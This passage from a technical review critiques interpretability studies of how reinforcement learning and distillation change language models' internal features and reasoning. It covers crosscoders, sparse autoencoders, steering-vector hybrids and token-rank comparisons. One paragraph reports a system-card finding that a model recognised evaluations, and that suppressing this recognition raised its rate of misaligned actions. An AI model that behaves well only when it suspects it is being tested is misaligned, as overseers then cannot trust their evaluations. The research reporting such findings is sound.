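Shi and colleagues also saved a checkpoint of each model after every fifth of the training pass and trained a new crosscoder on each checkpoint paired with the base. They then compared the 50 features with the highest NRN at each checkpoint. Under SFT, many of the 50 were already present at the first checkpoint and stayed to the end. Under RL, adjacent checkpoints had almost none in common until late in training. They infer that SFT fixes its features quickly, while RL keeps exploring and reordering them.

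This requires matching features across ten separately trained crosscoders, and the paper doesn't describe how that was done. If features were matched by number and each crosscoder started from different random weights, two lists of 50 from a dictionary of 32,768 (the size Baek and Tegmark used) would share fewer than 0.1 features on average, for SFT as well as RL. The SFT lists overlapped a lot, so either the features must have been matched another way, or all the crosscoders must have started from the same weights, which would keep the numbering roughly aligned.

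Even with perfect matching, low overlap could be noise. Suppose that no feature's true NRN changes between two checkpoints, and that training a crosscoder adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Take 32,768 features with normally distributed true scores:

| Standard deviation of true NRN | Features common to both top-50 lists |
|---|---|
| 0.05 (large changes, as after SFT) | about 32 |
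| 0.005 (small changes, as after RL) | fewer than 1 |

The features are equally stable in both rows. In the second row, most of the top 50 features are there because of chance error. The overlap would also rise late in RL, as it did, because the real changes would have had more time to grow.

The size of the error in these crosscoders is unknown, but dictionaries vary between training runs. Chen and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on the same data shared only about 30% of their features. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a data release for an anonymous paper, tests the effect of retraining alone by retraining an SAE on activations from an unchanged base model. The features move even though each new SAE starts from the previous one.

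There is some evidence that RL can leave a tail that is more than noise. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version they had tuned on mathematics using GRPO and LoRA. With their method of selecting features, the features specific to the tuned model reappeared when they retrained the crosscoder with other random seeds.

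The control experiments show why stability across seeds isn't enough to attribute a feature to training. When both sides received identical activations from the base model, none of 12 crosscoders found a model-specific feature. When the two sides received base-model activations from different halves of the data, the crosscoders found 50 to 200 times as many model-specific features as in the real comparison, and these were about as stable across seeds. A crosscoder will reliably label features as model-specific whenever its two inputs differ systematically, even if the difference has nothing to do with training.

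A better design would train a single crosscoder on the base and all five checkpoints, so that each feature can be followed across them. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) does this for selected pre-training checkpoints. Training several crosscoders on one RL checkpoint would also show how much their features overlap when the model hasn't changed.

The learning-rate problem also affects the claim that SFT settles early. By its first saved checkpoint, the SFT model had received about 73 updates, enough to move a weight by up to 0.0037. That is five times the lower estimate of the most a weight could move in the whole RL run.

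### Choosing the "generalization-controlling" features

The RL-trained models saw only mathematics problems, yet their scores rose on most of the other tests. To find out why, Shi and colleagues selected features in four steps:

1. For each of the five general tests, collect the questions that the RL-trained model answered correctly and the base model got wrong.
2. Take both models' activations at the final token, and calculate the features' strengths by running each model's encoder on its own.
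3. Score each feature by its average strength in the RL-trained model minus its average strength in the base. Keep the features that score at least 20% of the highest score on that test.
4. Keep only the features selected on all five tests.

This left 50 features for the 4B model and 16 for the 7B model. Some of the sets selected on different tests overlapped by more than 80%, which the researchers take as strong evidence that the features support generalization regardless of subject.

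The overlap could also be an artifact of the prompts and the encoder. Prompts in the LM Evaluation Harness usually end with the same word, "Answer:", so the activations at the final token may be similar on all five tests. Readings from a single encoder also include the arbitrary matrix *M* described earlier. If the two models have almost the same activation *h*, the difference between their readings (before ReLU) includes 2*Mh*. With a similar *h* on every test, the same features would rank highest each time, even if RL had not changed them.

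Repeating the procedure on questions that both models answered correctly would test whether the 50 features are specific to successful generalization. If it selected the same features, they wouldn't be.

### Interventions on questions chosen by their outcome

To test whether the features matter, Shi and colleagues set them to zero in the RL-trained models and, separately, set them to a fixed strength of 3.0 in the base models. They measured the effect only on questions that the RL-trained model had answered correctly and the base model had got wrong. They also tested on LogiQA (logical reasoning, four options) and PIQA (everyday physics, two options), which they had not used to select the features.

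Before any intervention, the RL-trained model answers all of these questions correctly and the base model answers none correctly, so accuracy can only fall for the first and rise for the second. Any intervention that changes some answers will therefore appear to work in both directions. The table shows the changes in percentage points, along with the gain expected if the intervention made the base model guess at random.

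| Test | Gain from guessing | Base gain, 4B | Base gain, 7B | RL loss, 4B | RL loss, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 36.3 | 12.5 | 46.2 | 21.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 36.0 | 24.4 | 43.9 | 24.4 |
| HeadQA | 25 | 21.2 | 14.3 | 21.2 | 23.8 |
| SciQ | 25 | 38.0 | 55.6 | 14.0 | 44.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| LogiQA | 25 | 23.3 | 24.0 | 24.5 | 24.0 |
| PIQA | 50 | 28.2 | 32.9 | 17.6 | 11.8 |

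Seven of the 14 gains are no better than guessing, including all four on the new tests. The clearest case is PIQA, where each question has two options and the starting answer is wrong, so any change of answer is a correction. The 4B model's gain of 28.2 points therefore shows only that it changed its answer on 28.2% of the questions.

The gain of 55.6 points on SciQ is much harder to get by guessing. But guessing is too weak a baseline for these questions, because a small amount of RL was enough to change the model's answer to the right one on each of them. In many cases the right answer was probably the base model's close second choice, and a random perturbation would then produce it more than one time in four. The uncertainty in the gain depends on the number of questions in each set, which Shi and colleagues don't report. With 45 questions, for example, the standard error on 55.6% would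 be about seven points.

An intervention can look helpful on such a set while making the model worse overall. Suppose that a base model answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, and RL fixes 50 of the other 300. Suppose also that an intervention makes the base model switch to a random other option on 30% of all questions. Of the 50 selected questions, 15 answers change and about 5 become correct, a gain of 10 percentage points. Across the whole test, 210 correct answers become wrong and 30 wrong ones become correct, so accuracy falls from 70% to 52%. Reporting accuracy on the full tests would reveal such a drop.

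The experiment also needs a control with random features that match the selected ones in number, typical activity and decoder length. Shi and colleagues report no such control, but Fujisawa and Kondo included a random-feature control in their study. In 100 paired trials, removing the features specific to their GRPO-tuned model did not have a detectably more specific effect on the task than removing random features of matched magnitude. This is the closest published test to the 4B experiment. It doesn't refute that experiment's result, because Fujisawa and Kondo used LoRA and selected features by their decoder norms, while the 50 features in the 4B experiment were chosen by how much more active they were after RL.

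Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already contain the necessary circuitry and only fail to activate it. That may be true, but these gains would support it only if they exceeded the gains from random features. The features may also have little to do with reasoning. The procedure selected them using general-knowledge questions, which the models probably answered without writing anything out, and used no mathematics test. The features therefore don't explain how RL raised the 4B model's MATH500 score from 26% to 77%.

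### Other RL comparisons, and how large they get

*OLMo-2-1B DPO→RLVR1 crosscoder (layer 12, TopK k=64)*, a small public release, isolates RL from the earlier stages of training by comparing a one-billion-parameter open model immediately before and after one stage of RL. The earlier checkpoint had already been through SFT and DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers). The crosscoder has 8,192 features and explains about 87% of the variance.

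The features that RL modified most were about twice as selective for reasoning text as the ones it left unchanged. Over the full pipeline of SFT, DPO and RL, the more heavily modified features were instead less selective. These results suggest that RL concentrates its changes on features already used for reasoning, which a count of new features would miss. But the evidence comes from one person's release and covers one model and one layer. The correlation between modification and selectivity is also only 0.25, so selectivity accounts for about 6% of the variation.

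*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* reaches a different conclusion for tool calling. It uses dedicated crosscoders and reports a compact set of RL-specific features that cause tool calls in Qwen2.5-3B. These crosscoders produce exclusive features by design, so the evidence has to come from the interventions. Tool calls also have a rigid format that a base model may seldom produce, so RL may be more likely to add something for tool calling than for mathematics.

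The largest RL-trained models in this group have eight billion parameters:

| Study | Parameters | RL training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 crosscoder | 1B | One stage, after SFT and DPO |
| Chen and colleagues | 1.7B | GRPO on function calling |
| Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use | 3B | Tool use |
| Fujisawa and Kondo | 4B | GRPO on mathematics, with LoRA |
| Shi and colleagues | 4B, 7B and 8B | GRPO on mathematics |
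| Chen and colleagues (Tulu 3) | 8B | PPO or GRPO, after SFT and DPO |

For the last row, Chen and colleagues applied their feature-pair measure to each stage of Tulu 3, a public training pipeline that starts from Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap between the checkpoints before and after a stage was 0.67 for SFT, 0.80 for DPO, and 0.96 or 0.91 for RL, depending on the algorithm. RL therefore changed the features least. The two RL versions had an overlap of 0.90, so they differed from each other at least as much as either differed from the checkpoint before RL. The pipeline has only one public checkpoint per stage and algorithm, so these differences can't be compared with the variation between reruns.

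Hu and colleagues' adapters cover a larger model, QwQ-32B, but it is a mixed checkpoint. No published study seems to have used a crosscoder or SAE to compare a frontier-scale RL checkpoint with its base. The nearest is Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which compares an earlier training snapshot with the final model. Four SAE features, including one for fake or suspicious content, had become more active on tests for misaligned behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed these and other directions related to recognising a test, the final model mentioned being tested less often in 100 artificial scenarios. Suppressing some of the directions also raised its rate of misaligned actions from zero to as much as 8–9%.

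As a control, Anthropic also suppressed ten random SAE features with vectors of the same length. Suppressing them reduced the model's mentions of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions. A random-feature control is therefore practical even at that scale. However, the comparison covers a stretch of training as a whole and doesn't isolate the effects of RL or cover changes in reasoning.

DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero are the obvious public candidates for a larger study. Both have 671 billion parameters, and they differ only in R1-Zero's RL training. That training lasted for thousands of steps, compared with about 370 batches of problems in the runs by Shi and colleagues. A crosscoder trained on the pair could show whether RL still adds few new features when it runs for much longer.

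## Does RL teach new ways of reasoning, or when to use old ones?

Counts of crosscoder features can't show whether RL relies on abilities the base model already had, because RL may change too little for a crosscoder to detect. Venhoff and colleagues instead add steering vectors to the base model at selected moments and measure how close this hybrid model comes to the reasoning model's accuracy. They call the approach constructive model diffing, because they try to rebuild the difference between two models from interpretable parts.

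The parts are the mechanisms (here, one steering vector for each kind of reasoning step) and the heuristics for when to use them. If RL mainly teaches timing, a base model given the timing from an outside source should perform almost as well as the RL-trained one.

In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Venhoff and colleagues report that hybrids recovered roughly 76% of the accuracy gap for RL-trained models but only 11% for distilled ones. They conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The contrast also appears when both models share a base, but their explanation for it is less certain.

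### Sorting sentences into a few kinds of step

Venhoff and colleagues use SAEs with only 5 to 15 features, compared with thousands in the SAEs described so far, so each feature has to cover a whole kind of reasoning step. They average the reasoning model's activations over each sentence it writes, then train the SAE on these averages with at most three features active per sentence. With so few features, the SAE in effect sorts sentences into groups. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, used 430,122 sentences from answers to exam questions in many subjects.

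A language model then read examples from each group and wrote a title and description for it. The ten categories for Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B include "Algebraic Manipulation Steps", "Answer Declarations" and "Legal Findings and Conclusions". Venhoff and colleagues chose the layer and the number of categories partly by how reliably a second language model could use the descriptions to recognise members of each category.

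The groups could depend on the SAE's random starting weights, so the 2026 version tests whether they are stable across seeds. Comparing directions by cosine alone would be a weak test, because in the first version the directions for different categories had cosines close to 1. Two SAEs could therefore have nearly parallel directions and still sort the sentences differently. Venhoff and colleagues expect other sorting methods to work about as well, since their argument needs only a reasonable set of categories.

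### One vector for each kind of step

To train the vectors, they had each reasoning model answer 9,794 questions, just over half from the MATH training set and none from MATH500. They then ran the base model on these answers and kept only the positions where its most likely token differed from the one the reasoning model had written. The SAE assigned each of these positions to a category *c*.

Steering changes the base model's activation *h* to

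h + α(h, c) V_c,

where V_c is the vector for category *c* and α is a strength that a small network calculates from *h*. Training adjusts the vectors and the small network to make the reasoning model's token more probable. The base model's own weights stay fixed. Results varied between runs, so Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of vectors for each pair of models and kept the set that did best on 788 separate problems.

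The hybrid model then writes an answer one token at a time:

1. The base model and the reasoning model both read the problem and the text so far.
2. If they prefer the same next token, the base model writes it without steering.
3. If they disagree, the SAE reads the reasoning model's activations and picks the most active category.
4. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model produces the token.

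In one example, the task was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if the quadratic ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The hybrid of Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried other values and reached the correct answer, 17. Without steering, the base model failed. The hybrid steered about 12% of the tokens, using vectors for six categories, such as calculation and problem decomposition. None of the six was specifically for checking, so the base model apparently did the checking itself.

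### What the hybrids recovered

Gap recovered is the hybrid's gain over the base model divided by the reasoning model's gain:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base).

The fairest comparison is at 32B, where the RL-trained and distilled models both started from Qwen2.5-32B. These are the results on MATH500:

| Reasoning model | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Reasoning model accuracy | Gap recovered |
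|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (RL) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |

The two gaps are almost the same size, so the difference in recovery comes from the hybrids' gains, which were 20.7 points for one and 5.4 for the other. With 500 problems, the standard error on each gain is about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the two reasoning models trained on different problems.

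The 76% average for RL overstates recovery for the larger models. On MATH500 and a second set of 1,000 MATH problems, the 7B and 32B pairs recovered only 49–60%. If the average weights every result equally, the remaining results, from the two smaller pairs and the easier GSM8K benchmark of school maths problems, must average about 87%. Some of this recovery may have little to do with reasoning. For the 0.5B pair, about 30% of the steering went to "Answer Declarations", so part of the gain could come from stating a final answer clearly enough for the grader to find it.

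The four distilled pairs average about 8.5%. The abstract's figure of 11% matches the results only if QwQ-32B, the mixed checkpoint, counts as distilled, which implies an average of about 20% for QwQ. A different abstract on the conference's poster page, also by Venhoff and colleagues, counts QwQ among five RL-trained models. That would lower the RL average to about 65%, so the contrast between RL-trained and distilled models holds whichever group includes QwQ.

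The hybrids for distilled models did worse despite more frequent steering:

| Reasoning model | Tokens steered on MATH500 | Most used category (share of steered tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | 5.9% | Algebraic Manipulation Steps (36%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 4.9% | Substitution and Computation (19%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 5.9% | Stepwise Analysis (29%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 12.2% | Performing Calculations (37%) |
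| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.0% | Metacognitive Self-Prompts (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12.5% | Restating the Question (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12.9% | Problem Restatement (82%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 23.4% | Evaluating Expressions (41%) |
| QwQ-32B | 22.7% | Arithmetic Computation Steps (27%) |

The categories lean towards mathematics, and all three benchmarks are mathematical. For the RL-trained models, most of the steering gets the base model to calculate, substitute or work through steps. Nobody doubts that a base model can do these things, so the RL result is weaker evidence about backtracking or checking, the behaviours people usually have in mind when they ask whether reasoning training creates something new.

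### The first version reached a different conclusion

The October 2025 version covered four distilled models and QwQ-32B, which it described as RL-trained. In its main result, the QwQ hybrid recovered 91% of the gap on MATH500. It concluded that RL mainly teaches models when to use ways of reasoning they already have, and suggested that distillation may do the same. The 2026 version adds the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, classifies QwQ as mixed and reverses the suggestion about distillation.

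The distilled results changed a great deal between versions. On MATH500, the hybrid for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B recovered 57.1% of the gap in the first version and 14.8% in the second. Part of the drop comes from a wider gap, since the distilled model's own score rose from 86.0% to 97.5%. The hybrid's original gain of 15.2 points would have recovered about 42% of the new gap. The rest of the drop comes from that gain shrinking to 5.4 points.

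The method changed in several ways between the two versions. The first prompted the base model to reason step by step, while the second uses a plain question-and-answer prompt, so any reasoning has to come from the steering. The first also added a general "bias" vector, trained on random samples of the reasoning model's answers. At each step, it tried several steering strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability. The reasoning model therefore directly influenced the wording, which makes the second version a cleaner test of the base model's abilities. Still, the same distilled checkpoint looked mostly recoverable under one procedure and mostly unrecoverable under the other, so a low figure partly reflects the procedure used.

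The first version's ablations, all on QwQ and MATH500, show how much each part contributed. The base model scored 63.4% and QwQ 86.4%.

| Steering | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Bias vector and random directions | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias vector and trained vectors, category chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

The trained vectors helped only when the SAE chose the category. With random choices, they did no better than random directions, given a standard error of nearly two points on each score. This supports the claim that timing matters. But the bias vector alone, which shifts the model towards QwQ's general way of writing regardless of timing, produced almost two-thirds of the hybrid's gain, more than choosing the right step at the right moment added.

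### How much help does the reasoning model give?

The reasoning model processes every token of the hybrid's answer and helps determine every intervention. Some of this is unavoidable, because the experiment deliberately takes its timing from the reasoning model. But the timing signal can also carry information about the solution, since a disagreement between the two models indicates that the base model's first choice is not what a model much better at math would write next.

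Venhoff and colleagues argued in the first version of their paper that 15 vectors can't hold enough information to spell out solutions to hundreds of different problems. That is true of the vectors themselves, but the sequence of choices about when to steer and which vector to use can hold far more. With ten categories and steering on 12% of tokens, these choices could carry up to about 0.9 bits per token, or 900 bits over a 1,000-token response, and a three-digit answer needs only about ten bits. This is an upper limit, and a vector for "Performing Calculations" is a poor way to convey a specific number. The reasoning model is more likely to help by steering the base model away from mistakes.

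Training a classifier to choose the moments and categories from the base model's activations alone would remove this help. If such a hybrid still recovered 60% of the gap at 32B, that would be much stronger evidence that the base model lacked only the ability to tell when to use each kind of reasoning.

### Missing mechanisms or weak vectors?

Low recovery for distilled models has a similar problem. Venhoff and colleagues concede that it may reflect weak vectors rather than mechanisms missing from the base model. Each category has only one vector, so the base model could have a behaviour that doesn't respond to steering because it needs several directions or changes at several layers. The taxonomy can also cause low recovery. In the R1-Distill-Qwen-14B hybrid, two categories account for 99% of the steering on MATH500, so its steering had very little variety.

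The training text may put distilled models at a further disadvantage. Venhoff and colleagues limited the reasoning models' answers to 2,048 tokens. A replacement model for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, built with transcoder adapters, wrote about 7,200 tokens per answer, so the limit may keep only the opening of many distilled models' answers. The examples would then lack later checks and changes of approach.

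Venhoff and colleagues present a second finding in support of the first: the vectors reached a much lower training loss for the RL-trained models. But loss also depends on how probable the target token was to begin with. Suppose that a vector multiplies the odds of the target token by 20:

| Target token's probability before steering | After steering | Loss after steering |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 0.18 |
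| 0.1% | 2% | 3.9 |

The vector is equally effective in both rows, but the base model would write the token in the first case and almost never in the second. If RL-trained models mostly write tokens that were already plausible under the base model, their vectors will have a lower loss and their hybrids will recover more. The two findings would then have one cause, which might be the size of the change rather than its kind. Comparing the vectors on RL and distilled targets that started with the same probability would help to separate the effects of size and kind.

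### RL as a choice among the base model's own tokens

Independent evidence suggests that RL-trained models do write such tokens. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four pairs of base and RL-trained models on MATH-500. The base model wrote each answer by always taking its most likely token. At every position, they recorded the RL-trained model's most likely token after the same text.

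| Base model and RL algorithm | Different choice, in base model's top five | Different choice, outside top five | Average rank of RL model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 |

The base and RL-trained models chose different tokens at only 1–4% of positions, where the RL-trained model usually chose the token the base model ranked second or third. These positions were concentrated where the base model was uncertain. Its entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was 8 to 13 times as high there as elsewhere. Akgül and colleagues describe RL as "sparse policy selection", meaning that it changes the model's choice of token at a few points and leaves its other choices the same.

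The PPO model in the table is Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which Venhoff and colleagues also used. Their hybrid steered 5.9% of its tokens on MATH500, close to the 4.1% disagreement here. If the RL-trained model's token is often the base model's second choice, modest steering may be enough to produce it, which would make RL hybrids easy to build.

Akgül and colleagues also tested whether these few tokens cause the gain in accuracy. While the base model wrote an answer, they replaced its token with the RL-trained model's most likely token wherever the two differed. The result matched the RL-trained model's accuracy exactly, but it had to, because this procedure reproduces that model's own answer. The control, which inserted random tokens from the base model's top 20, did no better than the base model. Always inserting the base model's second choice would be a harder control to beat.

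In a more informative variant of the test, they inserted the RL-trained model's choice only where the base model's entropy exceeded a fixed threshold, which left some disagreements uncorrected. Changing 1.2–8.3% of tokens this way matched the RL-trained model's accuracy for the 7B GRPO pair, came close for the PPO pair and substantially improved on the base model in the other two. The base model's uncertainty is therefore a fairly good guide to where RL matters, although the RL-trained model still supplied the tokens.

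A solution can be out of the base model's reach even if every token in it is among that model's top five choices. Suppose that an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 40 forks and the base model has a 20% chance of taking the right branch at each. It would take all 40 right branches about once in 10²⁸ attempts. The true odds are far better, because many forks are matters of wording and many routes lead to the answer. But RL could still assemble familiar steps into a strategy that the base model would almost never follow. Whether that counts as a new way of reasoning depends partly on the definition, and can't be settled by token ranks or steering vectors.

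### Can a much smaller amount of training do the same?

If RL only has to correct a few choices, a small change to the model should be enough. Akgül and colleagues added a LoRA adapter to each base model, amounting to 0.27–0.49% of its parameters, and trained it on 100 problems to match the RL-trained model's token probabilities. The adapter reached the RL-trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K. They did not fit such an adapter to a distilled model, so the result doesn't show that a small correction is specific to RL.

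They also built a training method, ReasonMaxxer, that needs no RL-trained model. The base model answers each of 150 problems 20 times, and the method keeps 50 that received both right and wrong answers. At high-entropy positions, training raises the probability of tokens from correct answers and lowers that of tokens from wrong ones. At other positions, it keeps the model close to the base. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised MATH-500 accuracy from 29.8% to 50.2% and cost about $4. The SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoint, trained from the same base with ordinary GRPO, scored 49.6% and cost an estimated $200. Training on correct answers alone reached 39.8%.

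Akgül and colleagues' method is close to RL by the definition used here, although they call it RL-free, because the model learns from its own attempts and a reward for correct answers, with the same normalised advantage as GRPO. Unlike standard RL, it does not repeatedly generate new answers and update on them. The result suggests that one round of feedback on 1,000 attempts can achieve as much as a modest RL run.

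It is weaker evidence about long RL runs. In this evaluation, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 64.6% on MATH-500, against 63.6% for ReasonMaxxer, but Venhoff and colleagues measured 95.8% for the same Open-Reasoner-Zero checkpoint. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 43.6%, against 78.6% in the first version of Venhoff and colleagues' paper. Cutting off long answers could produce such low scores, and it would hurt the models that reason at greatest length. The claim that ReasonMaxxer matches full RL at 32B therefore needs a new evaluation. The token comparison doesn't depend on these scores, but it used text written by the base models and tested models no larger than 7B, so it may miss changes that appear only late in a long trace.

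### The structure of the written reasoning

Another way to compare the two kinds of training is to look at how the models organise their solutions. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a reasoning trace as a tree of partial solutions and a path through it. Each move along the path is a calculation, a check or a return to an earlier point to try something else. A language model extracts the tree and the path from the text. In a manual check on MATH-500, about 80% of its first attempts at extraction were correct.

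For RL, they followed two Qwen3 models through training, one on mathematics and the other on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24 and usually has to try many combinations. As training went on, the Game of 24 model moved between more distant parts of the tree, while the mathematics model made shorter jumps and a larger share of its attempts succeeded. RL changed how much each model explored in the direction that suited its task. This fits the idea that RL adjusts when a model uses a behaviour, though we can't tell from the text alone whether the mechanism behind that behaviour existed before RL.

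Zeng and colleagues studied distillation by comparing the R1-Distill-Qwen models with their base models and their teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Tree similarity measures how alike two models' trees are in shape. Action similarity (the paper's "jump similarity") measures how similarly the models move between calculating, checking and backtracking. Both equal 1 for a perfect match.

| Distilled model and task | Tree: base | Tree: teacher | Actions: base | Actions: teacher |
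|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, MATH-500 | 0.724 | 0.728 | 0.777 | 0.878 |
| 14B, Game of 24 | 0.354 | 0.426 | 0.852 | 0.905 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.745 | 0.716 | 0.790 | 0.879 |
| 32B, Game of 24 | 0.294 | 0.435 | 0.834 | 0.893 |

The distilled models are closer to the teacher than to the base in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is the 32B model's trees on MATH-500, where the 14B model's trees are also almost equally close to both. So in mathematics, distillation mainly transferred checking and backtracking, and changed little about how the models divided up a problem. The share of attempts that succeeded often fell after distillation.

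This is consistent with Venhoff and colleagues' view that distilled models take something substantial from the teacher, but it doesn't establish that they gained new mechanisms. Zeng and colleagues also put up to three of R1's traces into the prompts of two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. With more examples, both models' patterns of calculating, checking and backtracking became more like R1's, even though their weights hadn't changed. A model that can pick up this pattern from a prompt must already have much of what it needs to produce it.
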